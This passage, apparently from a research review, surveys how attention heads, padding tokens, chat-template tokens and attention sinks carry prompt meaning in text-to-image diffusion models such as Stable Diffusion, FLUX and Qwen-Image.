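| Colour | 7.33 | −3.39 to 5.33 |
| Material | 6.63 | −1.94 to 5.85 |

The relevance order did best for every concept, averaging 10.12 compared with 0.62 for the random orders. The margin is convincing for geometric patterns and image style, but less so for material, the concept in the copper example, where one of only three random orders came close.

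The method also worked in Stable Diffusion XL, which has 1,300 cross-attention heads. A sofa disappeared after the researchers weakened the 211 heads most relevant to furniture. When they started with the least relevant heads instead, the sofa remained visible until they had weakened 711. The method failed for facial expressions, even though the model drew happy and sad faces correctly. Weakening the most relevant heads first gave much the same results as weakening the least relevant first. Park and colleagues suspect their example words for this concept were too broad.

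The concepts each head matched best hardly changed during generation. Park and colleagues computed a relevance vector for every concept at every step, and the 1,700 vectors grouped by concept, not by step. So a head that matches animals best at step 5 tends to do so at step 45 too, although its influence on the picture may differ greatly between the two steps.

### One word with two meanings

Ambiguous words make a stricter test, because the text vector stays the same and only the heads' shares change. Given "a vase in lavender color", Stable Diffusion v1 often draws lavender plants. Park and colleagues multiplied the attention weights for "lavender" in each head by

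$$r_h = 2\,v_h^{\text{colour}} - v_h^{\text{plants}}$$

where $v_h$ is the head's relevance to each concept. This strengthens the word in heads that favour colours and weakens or reverses it in heads that favour plants. They tried ten ambiguous prompts with ten starting noises each, and 36 people counted the misread pictures. The share fell from 63.0% to 15.9%.

The result suggests that different heads extract the colour and the plant from the same vector. One exception was "a single rusted nut", where the correction removed the edible nut but did not produce the metal one. Changing the balance between heads can therefore suppress one meaning without generating the other.

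In another experiment, Park and colleagues added a concept for physical and chemical processes to their list and gave Stable Diffusion XL the prompt "a plastic car melting". The melting disappeared and the car remained when they weakened the heads for processes first, and the reverse happened when they started with the heads for vehicles. This is what we would expect if the heads had separate jobs, but the researchers show only two prompts of this kind, and the look of plastic also changed early when they targeted the melting.

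Relevance scores can also improve attribution maps. In their 2026 follow-up, Park and colleagues separated the two meanings of "mouse" by averaging the maps of only the 30 heads most relevant to animals or the 30 most relevant to electronics.

They then measured how well such maps matched a segmentation program's outlines in 100 generated pictures of ten kinds of animal. The table gives the mean IoU in per cent at three cut-offs for turning a map into a mask.

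| Heads in the average | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.4 | Cut-off 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 (DAAM) | 74.9 | 75.4 | 62.6 |
| 20 most relevant | 74.4 | 70.0 | 53.9 |
| 30 most relevant | 77.0 | 77.7 | 67.9 |
| 40 most relevant | 76.7 | 74.1 | 63.2 |
| 30 least relevant | 66.5 | 61.7 | 46.5 |

The gain over DAAM is small and sensitive to how many heads are averaged. At a cut-off of 0.4, averaging 20 or 40 heads gave worse maps than averaging all of them, and the researchers chose the number 30 using the same pictures they tested it on. The gap between the most and least relevant heads is larger and is better evidence that heads specialise. But the 30 heads that match animals least also outlined them fairly well at the lowest cut-off, so the ability to locate an animal is not confined to a few heads.

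### Heads in models with joint attention

Single heads also have distinct effects in Stable Diffusion 3. Ahn, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Perturbation Guidance via Attention Head Selection*, disturbed one head at a time by making every token attend only to itself. They then pushed the picture away from the disturbed prediction:

$$\hat\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_{\text{original}} - w\,\epsilon_{\text{disturbed}}$$

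With a positive $w$, this exaggerates the head's normal contribution. One head in layer 11 slanted the picture, while others made it darker or bluer. Combining the slanting head with one in layer 1 that affected lighting produced both changes.

Heads within one layer also differed in the quality of the pictures they gave when disturbed individually. Disturbing only the heads that gave good pictures worked better than disturbing the whole layer, even in layers where disturbing every head had given poor results. These experiments show that heads differ in their visual effects, but not that they carry different words. Making a token attend only to itself cuts the exchange between image patches as well as the connection to the text, so a head that darkens the picture may have nothing to do with the word "dark".

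Some heads seem to matter mainly for assembling the picture. Li and colleagues found that silencing even a small share of the heads in Qwen-Image that focus on attention between image tokens reduced the output to incoherent patches. Their transplants of heads between two prompts suggest that a different group carries the object's identity.

Other evidence appears to contradict specialisation. Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, studied prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book", for which FLUX.1-dev sometimes leaves out an object. They trained a linear classifier for each of the model's 1,368 heads to predict whether an object would appear in the final picture. Each classifier used the head's key vector for the object's word, taken from the intermediate denoising steps. Classifiers for the early layers did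 little better than chance, but the best classifier reached 91.0%, and at least 300 exceeded 80%.

Many heads can be accurate without doing the same job, because the residual stream can carry the same information to hundreds of them, regardless of how each one uses it.

Baek and colleagues also intervened by shifting the word's keys in the 300 best heads in the direction typical of missing objects. This made the model more likely to draw the object. On prompts with two to six objects, the average success rate rose from 47% to 61%, and for six objects, from 18% to 40%. The signal clearly affects the picture when all 300 heads change together, but this test can't show how much any one head matters.

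### Directions inside a head

A single head can also do more than one thing. Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, looked for finer divisions by separating where a head sends information from what it sends. With $c$ for the text vectors, $z$ for the image features and $A$ for the attention weights, one head adds

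$$\Delta z = A(z,c)\; c\,W_{OV}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O$$

to the image features. The matrix $W_{OV}$ combines the value projection with the head's part of the layer's final linear map, and determines what a token adds when a position attends to it. The weights $A$ change as the picture forms, but $c$ and $W_{OV}$ do not, so in a U-Net each word offers a given head the same vector at every step.

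Bae and colleagues split this matrix with a singular value decomposition:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{T}$$

Each term is a separate channel. It measures how far the text vector points along $u_i$, multiplies the result by the strength $\sigma_i$, and adds that much of $v_i$ to the image features. To find the channels for a concept, the researchers compare two prompts, such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style". They average the text vectors of each prompt into one vector $\bar c$ and compute

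$$\Delta s_i = \sigma_i\,(\bar c_{\text{concept}} - \bar c_{\text{base}})\cdot u_i$$

Suppose a head has two channels with strengths 3 and 1, and adding "in Van Gogh style" moves the text vector by 0.1 along $u_1$ and by 1.0 along $u_2$. Multiplying each movement by its channel's strength gives channel scores of 0.3 and 1.0, so the weaker channel carries most of the difference. The head's overall score is the length of the vector (0.3, 1.0), about 1.04. Bae and colleagues also found large scores in real heads' channels throughout the range of strengths, not just among the strongest.

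Researchers ranked the channels of all 195 cross-attention heads in Stable Diffusion 2.1 together, then generated pictures using only the highest-ranked channels. The channels for Van Gogh and Picasso produced stylistic patterns without a scene, and those for neon light produced glowing outlines. The channels for nudity produced complete human figures, so content such as nudity may need a fuller representation than a style does.

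Several heads responded strongly to Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso, but a different set of channels within those heads responded to each painter. A head can therefore specialise in style in general while its channels distinguish between painters. The sets for Van Gogh and Monet overlapped noticeably, so the separation is incomplete.

Removing a concept such as nudity required removing 15–20% of all channels, and removing more than 30% could damage the whole picture. Bae and colleagues compared their choice of channels with scaling whole heads, but did not report a control with randomly chosen channels. They also tested the removal on prompts designed to produce nudity. Setting the top 20% of channels in Stable Diffusion v1.4 to zero reduced the share of pictures in which a detector found nudity from 25.0% to 4.2% on one collection of prompts. On a harder set, made with an attack called Ring-A-Bell,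 the share fell from 97.9% to 41.1%. The remaining 80% of channels can evidently still carry the content when the prompt is unusual enough.

This ranking uses what a head would add for a word but ignores the attention weights, so a head could score highly even if image positions almost never attend to the relevant tokens. Park and colleagues' head relevance vectors use the match between queries and keys but leave out what the head adds. Neither score measures how one head's output affects what another head does.

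### A circuit that puts one object above another

Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, traced such a connection in models small enough to examine completely. They trained diffusion transformers from scratch to draw two coloured shapes from captions such as "red square is above blue circle". A circuit is a set of components that perform a task together, and to explain one, researchers must show what each component passes to the next.

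The training set had 10,000 images of 128 × 128 pixels, each showing two different shapes (circle, square or triangle), one red and one blue, on a grey background. Leaving aside overlapping shapes, the captions used eight relations: left, right, above, below and the four diagonals. The models followed the design of PixArt-α, and the largest had 12 layers of 12 heads.

Wang and colleagues compared several ways of encoding the caption. In the simplest, each token has a fixed random vector plus a code for its position in the sentence. The vector for "above" then contains nothing about the square or the circle, so the diffusion transformer has to combine the words itself. Without the position code, "red square above blue circle" and "blue circle above red square" are the same collection of vectors, and relation accuracy fell from 84% to 21%.

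To find the heads involved, the researchers grouped image positions by the object drawn there and text tokens by their role, then averaged the attention between groups over all denoising steps. In the largest model with random vectors, one head stood out for its attention from the first object's image positions to the relation word. They call it L2H8 (layer 2, head 8, counting from zero).

L2H8 is active from the first step, when the picture is still pure noise. It can work that early because the image tokens carry codes for their own positions. The head's score for "above" at image position $s$ is roughly

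$$\Phi_s = (p_s W_Q)\cdot(v_{\text{above}} W_K)$$

where $p_s$ is the position code and $v_{\text{above}}$ is the word's vector after a small network has processed it. Training has shaped $W_Q$ and $W_K$ so that $\Phi_s$ is high at the top of the image and falls steadily towards the bottom. For "below and right", the map is the sum of the maps for "below" and "right".

An example with invented numbers shows how such a gradient marks a place. Suppose the score for "above" is 2 in the top row of the image, 0 in the middle and −2 at the bottom, and four other tokens always score 0. After the softmax over the five tokens, "above" receives 65% of the attention in the top row, 20% in the middle and 3% at the bottom. Positions near the top therefore receive much more of the value vector for "above", which marks them as the place where the first object belongs.

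Two layers later, another head, L4H3, connects each object's image positions to the matching shape word, whichever relation the caption states and whether the shape comes first or second. It is most active from about step 4 to step 8 of 14, after the relation head has marked the positions. In Wang and colleagues' account, marked positions attend to the word "square" through this head, and its output turns them into parts of a square.

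The researchers tested both heads by ablation. Removing L2H8's attention to the relation words lowered relation accuracy from 67% to 33%, while doing the same to other heads had a negligible effect. Removing L4H3's attention to the object words lowered shape accuracy from 90% to 76%, and doing the same to other heads again had little effect.

After the drop to 33%, the model seems to have little control over the arrangement without L2H8, since placing the two shapes at random would score roughly 30%. Random placement scores that high because the scoring rule accepts an object as "above" if it is at least slightly higher than the other, even if it is also far to one side. Removing L4H3 had a weaker effect. Most shapes were still correct, so other heads must also be able to supply the shape.

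Ablation shows that both heads matter, but not that one depends on the other. To test the link, Wang and colleagues gave L4H3 an artificial input that combined the image's position codes with the output L2H8 produces for a relation word. L4H3 then attended to "square" from the tagged positions, but showed no clear pattern when given position codes alone. L2H8's output is therefore enough to direct L4H3's attention, even with no picture present. The test leaves out what the layers between the two heads would normally add. A stricter version would remove L2H8's tag only from L4H3's input during a full run and check where the square appears.

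The same kind of relation head developed in two smaller models but not in the smallest model, which had three layers with three heads each and a relation accuracy of only 5%.

### The same task with a real text encoder

Wang and colleagues also trained the same transformer with vectors from T5. It learned the task about as well but solved it differently, and no head clearly connected the objects to the relation word. In T5, every token can take in information from the whole sentence, so the relation can reach the image through other words.

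To find those words, the researchers blocked the image's attention to one token at a time. Blocking the relation word, colour words or filler had little effect. Blocking the first shape word lowered relation accuracy by 15%. Blocking the second lowered accuracy by 50% for shapes, shape-colour pairings and relations. Blocking attention to the end-of-sentence marker made generation fail completely.

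The word "square" in "blue circle is to the lower left of red square" therefore carries more than a shape. Wang and colleagues modelled its vector as a sum of four parts:

$$V^{*}_{\text{shape2}} \approx V_{\text{shape2}} + V_{\text{colour2}} + V_{\text{shape1}} + V_{\text{relation}}$$

This sum accounted for 73% of the variation in the T5 vectors, and the relation alone accounted for 12%. After the small network that prepares text vectors for the transformer, the relation's share rose to 21%, the largest of any part. Training apparently amplified the part that the transformer needed to place the objects.

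The decomposition also gave the researchers a way to find relation heads without generating pictures. For every head, they computed the score map between position codes and each relation vector, then compared it with an ideal slope in the right direction:

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \bar\Phi, \bar T\rangle}{\lVert\bar\Phi\rVert\,\lVert\bar T\rVert}$$

Here $\bar\Phi$ is the score map and $\bar T$ the ideal slope, both with their averages subtracted. A value near 1 means the map rises in the direction the relation names. By weighing the strength of the slope as well as its direction, they identified head L3H7, which produces the same kind of gradient as L2H8, but from the relation part of the second shape word.

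They confirmed the role of that word by editing its vector. In the example above, they subtracted the "lower left" part from the vector for "square" and added three times the "lower right" part. The objects moved to the new arrangement and kept their shapes and colours. Tripling the added part makes the relation stronger than in an ordinary prompt, but the vector they added determined the direction of the move.

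Adding "the" directly before a shape disrupted the T5 model, because the model stores the relation in an object's word and its training captions never used that wording. The table gives relation accuracy for the largest models.

| Form of the prompt | Random vectors | T5 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| square is above circle | 84% | 81% | 76% |
| square is above the circle | 86% | 50% | 78% |
| square above circle | 82% | 61% | 76% |
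| square above the circle | 84% | 40% | 77% |
| the square is above the circle | 83% | 53% | 79% |

With "the" before the second object, the T5 model still drew the right shapes in the right colours, slightly more often than before, but arranged them less accurately. Wang and colleagues found that the extra word shifts the second shape's vector along the same directions that encode relations. Averaged over all the prompts, the first object was about 34 pixels to the left of the second and 25 pixels higher, whereas without "the" the average offset was close to zero.

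They attribute this fragility to the model taking both the object and the relation from one word, but their results with CLIP suggest that this is only part of the explanation. In a smaller model with a CLIP encoder, blocking attention to the relation word also had little effect, and the second shape word again mattered most. Two heads in the model's first layer produced the gradients, and ablating both made the arrangement almost random. Yet the CLIP models stayed accurate when the prompt included "the". Fragility also depends on how far a small change in the sentence moves the shared word's vector along the relation directions, and on whether training included such changes.

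### From coloured shapes to a full-size model

The clearest circuit comes from the model least like those in ordinary use. It represents each word with an independent random vector, and its training pictures contain only two shapes on a grey background. Training on such a narrow task may also encourage a neat division of work between heads that a model with millions of concepts could not maintain.

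Wang and colleagues tried to apply the analysis to PixArt-Sigma, a full-size text-to-image model with T5 as its encoder. The model's spatial ability was already weak. Only eight of 30 object pairs gave results good enough to show that it could draw both objects in the stated relation. In some of the other pairs, one object tended to appear on the same side regardless of the prompt.

Wang and colleagues blocked single words in their best prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", and found that most of the spatial information came from the relation word, with some from the nouns. They consider this consistent with their small models, but the match is only partial, because blocking the relation word hardly affected the small T5 model. PixArt-Sigma seems to lie somewhere between the two circuits, at least for this prompt.

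The search through the weights found three heads in PixArt-Sigma whose score maps slope in the directions of the relations. Wang and colleagues report no ablation of these heads, so the heads remain candidates. The researchers did not try the search on Stable Diffusion XL, partly because its U-Net lacks the explicit position codes needed to compute a head's gradient from the weights alone.

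## Which tokens carry the prompt's meaning once generation has begun?

In Wang and colleagues' T5 model, a shape word carried much of the information about the spatial relation, so a text encoder can move meaning between tokens before denoising starts. The denoising network may then move it again. In the simplest account of generation, which ignores this movement, image tokens for "an apple in the style of Van Gogh" attend to "apple" and "Van Gogh" in every layer and take in their content afresh each time. If so, most of the image's attention to the text should fall on those words, the heads that attend to them should influence the object most, and tokens with no content of their own should be dispensable.

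Text-to-image models have many such tokens, including CLIP's start and end markers and the padding that extends the text to 512 positions in FLUX. In some newer models, a chat template also adds tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Image tokens can attend to all of these as easily as to a word like "apple".

### End markers in Stable Diffusion

CLIP's training compares the vector at the end marker with the vector of the image, so that marker has to summarise the caption. In *Padding Tone*, Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025) blanked every other text vector to test how much of the prompt the marker holds. The average CLIP score fell only from 0.34 to 0.30 in Stable Diffusion XL and from 0.33 to 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2. In *STEDiff*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used only one of the many end markers and still produced a picture similar to the one from the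 full prompt, "a man riding a bicycle".

*Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) concludes that the end markers influence the picture more than the words do. It tested this by replacing either the words or the end markers with zeros or random noise. Pictures made from intact words and noisy end markers lost their meaning. The comparison may be uneven, because end markers fill about 70 of the 77 positions when a prompt is short, so noise there disturbs far more of the input.

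A U-Net does not change its text vectors, so these results describe what the text encoder put into them. Image positions attend to the same text vectors in every cross-attention layer, as in the simple account, but they can get the prompt's content from the end markers as well as from the words.

### Replacing tokens with blanks

Toker and colleagues also tested whether padding carries a prompt's meaning. They encoded a prompt with its padding, then encoded padding alone to get "clean" vectors unaffected by any prompt. They generated one picture from the prompt's words and clean padding, and another from the prompt's own padding with clean vectors in place of the words. If the prompt mentions an apple and the second picture still shows one, the text encoder has put information about the apple into the padding.

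They tested six models on 500 prompts, with ten starting noises for each prompt. For the five models with published figures, the table gives the kernel inception distance (KID) between each set of pictures and the set generated from the full prompt. A lower KID means the two sets are more alike.

| Model | Text encoder while the image model trained | Words kept, padding clean | Padding kept, words clean |
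|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| FLUX | Frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| LDM | Trained | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | Trained | 7.37 | 0.48 |

When the text encoder was frozen, its padding tokens contributed almost nothing. Stable Diffusion XL's CLIP scores showed the same pattern. In LDM, an early latent diffusion model whose text encoder was trained together with the image model, the padding did carry content. In LLaMA-UNet, which connects the language model LLaMA to a U-Net, the padding carried more of the prompt than the words did.

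The models differ in many ways besides training, but an experiment within LLaMA-UNet supports training as the cause. Its developers had adapted LLaMA by adding a small set of trainable weights. When Toker and colleagues scaled those weights down, fewer padding tokens carried content. The content was also concentrated near the prompt, with CLIP scores of 0.30 for the first fifth of the padding, 0.23 for the second and 0.17 for the third.

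Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) report in *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that Stable Diffusion's padding carries some information from the prompt, mostly about style, and that inserting another prompt's padding can transfer that prompt's style. This seems to contradict the earlier finding for Stable Diffusion, but both results can be true. Padding from a different prompt can add a style that the words don't mention, while padding from the same prompt may only repeat what the words already supply. Toker and colleagues also treated the end marker separately from the padding, and in a CLIP model the end marker holds much of the summary.

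### Padding that gains content during denoising

FLUX updates its text vectors in every block, so padding that starts out nearly empty can gain content later. To test this, Toker and colleagues ran FLUX on the full prompt and on padding alone at the same time. Before every attention block at every step, they replaced the word vectors in the full-prompt run with vectors from the padding-only run. The image tokens could then get the prompt's content only from the padding. They also ran the reverse test, keeping the words and replacing the padding. The table gives CLIP similarities.

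| Text vectors kept from the full-prompt run | Similarity to the full prompt's picture | Similarity to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Words | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| All padding | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| First fifth of the padding | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Second fifth of the padding | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.10 |

On both measures, padding alone scored roughly halfway between no prompt and the full prompt. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", it produced a cosy picture that didn't match the rest of the prompt well. For "two dogs writing poetry", it kept several visual features of the original picture but lost the writing. The words alone produced the requested subject but often missed such visual details. Toker and colleagues conclude that FLUX uses padding as registers, tokens with little content of their own that the model uses to hold information during computation.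 They conclude the same about Stable Diffusion 3, although the scores are for FLUX.

The padding must have gained this content inside the denoising network, since the encoder had left almost none there. The experiment doesn't show whether the cosy look came from the words or the partly formed picture, because padding tokens can attend to both in the full-prompt run.

### Five template tokens in Qwen-Image

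Li and colleagues traced this kind of route in Qwen-Image, where the extra tokens come from a chat template. The template's fixed instructions come before the prompt, and Qwen-Image discards them once its language model has encoded them. It keeps the five tokens after the prompt: a marker that closes the user's message, a line break, a marker that opens the next message, the word "assistant" and another line break.

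For the prompt "An apple", image tokens placed 23% of their attention on these five tokens and 2% on the two prompt tokens. The template's share of the attention to text depends on the length of the prompt:

| Prompts | Average prompt tokens | Template's share of image-to-text attention | Attention per template token, relative to a prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, short descriptions of objects | 7.9 | 76% | 6.4 times |
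| Qwen-Image-Bench, in Chinese | 60.5 | 36% | 6.2 times |
| DPG-Bench, long and detailed | 82.1 | 29% | 7.2 times |

On long prompts, the prompt tokens together receive most of the attention, although each template token still receives far more than each prompt token. Other recent models show a similar concentration of attention on the template. On GenEval prompts, the template receives 92% of the attention to text in FLUX.2, which keeps 33 template tokens, and 67% in Krea-2-Turbo.

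At the input, the template tokens contain little about the prompt. When Li and colleagues combined the words of one prompt with the template vectors of another, the picture still showed what the words described. They also replaced the template vectors of 40 prompts with the average from 100 other prompts, and the resulting pictures had a median DINOv3 similarity of 0.99 to the normal ones. In a few cases, the object changed or the model drew a generic portrait of a person, as it also does from an empty prompt. Guidance corrected most of these failures, so the original template vectors contribute at least when guidance is weak.

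### How the apple became a banana

A token that carries almost none of the prompt's meaning at first can still gain it later, as padding tokens do in FLUX. An experiment by Li and colleagues is relevant to whether this also happens in Qwen-Image. They copied the queries, keys and values of selected heads from a run prompted with "A banana" into one prompted with "An apple", at both text and image positions.

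The apple became a banana after roughly 260 of the 1,440 heads when those that attend least to the prompt's words came first in the order. In the opposite order, the picture drifted towards the generic portrait. Other pairs of prompts gave the same result, as did FLUX.2 and Krea-2-Turbo. This is strong evidence against the simple account, in which the heads that attend most to "banana" introduce it.

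The experiment is weaker evidence that the template tokens carry the meaning of "banana". A head that attends little to the words may attend to the template or to other image tokens, and the ranking doesn't distinguish between these cases. The copied values also include values at image positions. By the second block of the banana run, these positions may already represent a banana, so copying their values can transfer it without the template.

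In an experiment in the paper's appendix, Li and colleagues copied the queries, keys and values of either the words or the template, block by block, and left the image tokens alone. Copying the words hardly changed the apple until nearly all the blocks were included, whereas copying the template changed the picture drastically after only a fraction of them. Neither produced a banana, and the picture again drifted towards the model's default.

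If the template tokens represented the object completely, copying them should have moved the picture towards a banana. Its drift towards the default instead suggests that the picture depends on the template tokens being in a suitable state, but that their content alone cannot specify the object. Li and colleagues partly agree, concluding that the words and especially the image tokens also carry some of the object's identity.

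### From the words to the picture to the template

Li and colleagues tested how the template tokens gain their content by restricting what those tokens could attend to, first in the first block alone and then in later blocks as well. Blocking attention from the template to the words left the apple almost intact. Blocking attention from the template to the image had little effect in the first block alone, but removed the apple once the mask covered the first two blocks.

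They infer that information about the object moves in three steps. Image tokens get it from the words in the first block, template tokens get it from the image tokens in the second, and later image layers can then get it from the template tokens. This route would explain why the template tokens don't need to attend to the words. It would also explain why masking the first block alone is harmless, since the image is still pure noise when that block begins.

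But the two masks differ greatly in size. For "An apple", one hides two tokens from the template and the other hides the entire image. The larger mask may put the template tokens into a state that never occurred in training, and this may make later blocks fail even if the template held no information about the apple. Hiding a random part of the image, or restoring the template's normal vectors after the mask, would help distinguish these explanations.

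Li and colleagues also found that the image's attention to each template token is close to zero in the first block, reaches half its later level only at block 11 of 60, and peaks around block 20. The template may therefore gain its content well before it has much effect on the image. Its effect may be small even then, since setting the text vectors to zero in the middle blocks, presumably including the template's, did little harm in *TexTailor*.

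Li and colleagues ran the transplants and masks in a single step of a distilled Qwen-Image. Using one step removes any influence from earlier steps, but it also leaves out whatever changes as the picture forms, including any shift from text to image as the source of content. The concentration of attention on the template was almost the same in the ordinary version, so it is not specific to the distilled model.

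### Early, middle and late blocks

Of the roughly 270 heads that turned the apple into a banana, Li and colleagues found 89 in the first ten blocks, 96 in the middle forty and 85 in the last ten. Copying only the early group changed the object cleanly, both from apple to banana and from banana to apple. Copying only the middle group had almost no effect, and copying only the late group changed the object but left distortions.

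They conclude that early blocks settle the object's identity, middle blocks carry it forward and late blocks refine it. The middle group's weak effect is less conclusive than it looks, because the test copied an average of only 2.4 heads per block there, against about nine in each of the other groups, and the remaining heads may have overridden the copied ones. The early group's success is more informative, and it fits the claim that the object enters the image tokens near the start of the network. Because the test used a single step, "early" refers to depth in the network, not time.

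Li and colleagues also used the ranking of heads to try to save computation. They removed the heads that attend most to the prompt's words during the last 80% of denoising steps. The table compares this with other choices, using GenEval accuracy and HPSv3, a learned measure of how much people like a picture.

| Heads removed | How they were chosen | GenEval | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.1 | 9.56 |
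| 288 | Most attention to the words | 75.5 | 9.29 |
| 288 | Most attention to the template | 69.6 | 8.03 |
| 288 | At random | 51.3 | 4.86 |
| 360 | Most attention to the words | 74.7 | 8.76 |

Removing 360 heads, a quarter of the total, cuts the computation in joint attention by 20% and lowers the GenEval score by 1.4 points. The gap between the two attention-based rankings supports the claim that attention to the template matters more than attention to the words. But removing random heads did far more harm than removing the heads that attend most to the template, probably because the random set includes many of the heads that assemble the picture.

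Li and colleagues' test does not fully support their description of the heads that attend to the words as causally inert. They did not prune during the first fifth of the steps because pruning did more damage there. Those heads may be needed to establish the apple and become dispensable only later.

### Suppressing sinks in Stable Diffusion

The template tokens in Qwen-Image are attention sinks, tokens that receive a very large share of attention regardless of their content. Sinks are common in transformers partly because a head's attention weights must sum to one, even when no token contains information useful to that head.

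In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa tested whether Stable Diffusion 3 depends on its attention sinks. At each step, they reduced the attention to the most-attended token in each head to nearly zero. They did this in layer 12 alone, where the strongest sink received about 9.5% of all attention, and in layers 6, 12 and 18 together.

Across 553 GenEval prompts, the average CLIP score changed by −0.0005 with one layer and +0.0009 with three, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. HPS-v2, an earlier measure of human preference, did not change significantly either. A vision-language model's answers to questions about the pictures also showed no loss. In Stable Diffusion XL, suppressing sinks in the middle of the U-Net left the CLIP score essentially unchanged over 100 prompts.

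The pictures did change, and Wu and Summa measured by how much with LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look. In a stricter test that hid one token from all the heads in layer 12, hiding the strongest sink gave a difference of 0.35, compared with 0.05 for a random token. Layout, viewpoint and colours shifted, but the requested subject remained. Hiding ten or more sinks lowered the preference score more than hiding the same number of random tokens, but the CLIP score stayed stable even with 50 hidden.

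These sinks therefore help determine which of many suitable pictures the model generates. The evidence that they don't affect the prompt's meaning is weaker, because it rests largely on CLIP scores. Wu and Summa took prompts from GenEval but didn't use its checks of the pictures.

A different group, Li, Yang and colleagues, used those checks in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026). They found frequent sinks in FLUX.1-dev at text position 7, the last text position and a corner of the image. Removing all three throughout generation lowered the GenEval score from 67.1 to 64.8, while the score on DPG-Bench's longer prompts rose slightly, from 83.7 to 84.2. The small drop in GenEval suggests that sinks can affect the content of images generated from short prompts in ways that a CLIP score might not detect.

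They also removed whole heads from Z-Image, another diffusion transformer. Removing the 50 heads whose attention was most concentrated on a single token lowered the average of four measures by 2.4%, compared with 1.8% for 50 random heads and 1.6% for the 50 least concentrated. The strongest sinks thus lie in heads that matter slightly more than average. This doesn't show that the sinks make those heads useful, because removing a head also removes everything else it does.

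### Do the two results conflict?

Li and colleagues found that disturbing Qwen-Image's template tokens could destroy the object, whereas Wu and Summa suppressed sinks without losing the subject. Their experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Li and colleagues | Wu and Summa |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Distilled Qwen-Image, one step | Stable Diffusion 3, 20 steps |
| Tokens | All five template tokens | The most attended tokens, usually one per head |
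| Intervention | Copy the tokens' internal vectors, or block what the tokens attend to | Block attention to the tokens |
| Extent | Progressively more of the 60 blocks | One or three of 24 layers |
| Result | The object can disappear | The picture changes, but its CLIP score does not |

Blocking the template tokens' own attention controls what information they receive, whereas blocking attention to a sink controls what other tokens receive from it. The direct counterpart of Wu and Summa's intervention would be to stop Qwen-Image's image tokens from attending to the template, but Li and colleagues report no such test. In their closest experiment, removing the heads that attend most to the template lowered GenEval accuracy by 6.5 points, a moderate loss.

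Stable Diffusion 3 also has more alternatives than Qwen-Image. On a short prompt, most of its 154 text positions hold padding or markers, so a head that loses one sink can attend to another. The sinks also remain in the other 21 or more layers, and the summary vector still provides coarse information about the prompt. Qwen-Image has only five template tokens, and copying or masking all of them leaves no similar substitute.

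It is also unclear whether the two studies examined the same kind of token. Wu and Summa recorded 48,000 sinks in Stable Diffusion 3, and all but one were text tokens, but they did not determine whether these were words, markers or padding. Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026) show in *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* that tokens without content of their own can differ greatly. They trained models that generate pictures from class labels, with extra register tokens added to the image patches. A simple classifier could identify the picture's class about 90% of the time from some registers, but only about 2% of the time from the registers with the largest vectors. These high-magnitude registers seem to absorb large activations without representing the picture.

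Starodubcev and colleagues also compared blank registers with tokens that contained the class label. They used FID, a distance between generated and real pictures (lower is better). In their smallest model, after 200 rounds of training, blank registers lowered the FID from 7.39 to 5.30, and label tokens lowered it to 4.71. Most of the label tokens' benefit therefore came from having extra tokens rather than from the label.

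The two results are therefore compatible. A token can receive a lot of attention even when the model can match the prompt without it, and one that starts with almost no information can become important later. It is still unclear how much information about the object Qwen-Image's template tokens carry themselves. Blocking the image's attention to them throughout an ordinary multi-step run would test this more directly than any of these experiments.

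### Text tokens that carry a reference image

FLUX.2 can edit images as well as generate them from text. To edit, the user supplies a reference image and an instruction, and the model processes their tokens in one sequence with the tokens of the new image. The reference image can therefore influence the new image directly or through the text tokens.

Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, separated these routes in FLUX.2 Klein 9B, a smaller version of the model. Their instructions never named the property under study. For example, they paired "draw a chair in this color" with a plain coloured square as the reference, so if the chair came out green, that colour had to come from the square.

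To find out what the text tokens had taken in, they first saved the text vectors after the eighth block of an editing run and used them as the text input for a new run with no reference image and an empty prompt. A vision-language model judged that the new picture showed the reference's style in 92% of cases, but never that it showed the same person. When they used a later block and a single denoising step, the reference colour appeared every time. For scenes such as a parking garage, the test was less strict because the judge accepted any visible trace of the reference. It found one in 77% of tasks that added an object and 69% of those that removed one.

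To test whether the model uses this content, they blocked either the text tokens or the new picture from attending to the reference throughout the network. They also copied text vectors between editing runs that shared an instruction but had different references.

| Test | Colour | Style | Person's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost when text could not attend to the reference | 86% | 97% | 46% |
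| Lost when the new picture could not attend to the reference | 13% | 16% | 77% |
| Transferred with all text vectors | 92% | 88% | 1% |
| Transferred with padding vectors only | 85% | 82% | 0% |
| Transferred with the instruction's vectors only | 0% | 3% | 0% |

Colour and style travel mainly through the text tokens, and within those almost entirely through the padding tokens. A person's identity depends more on direct attention from the new picture to the reference. Blocking the text route still caused the person's identity to be lost in 46% of cases, although Ge and colleagues write that identity bypasses the text tokens entirely. Either the text tokens help to preserve identity, or blocking them changes the picture enough for the judge to see someone else.

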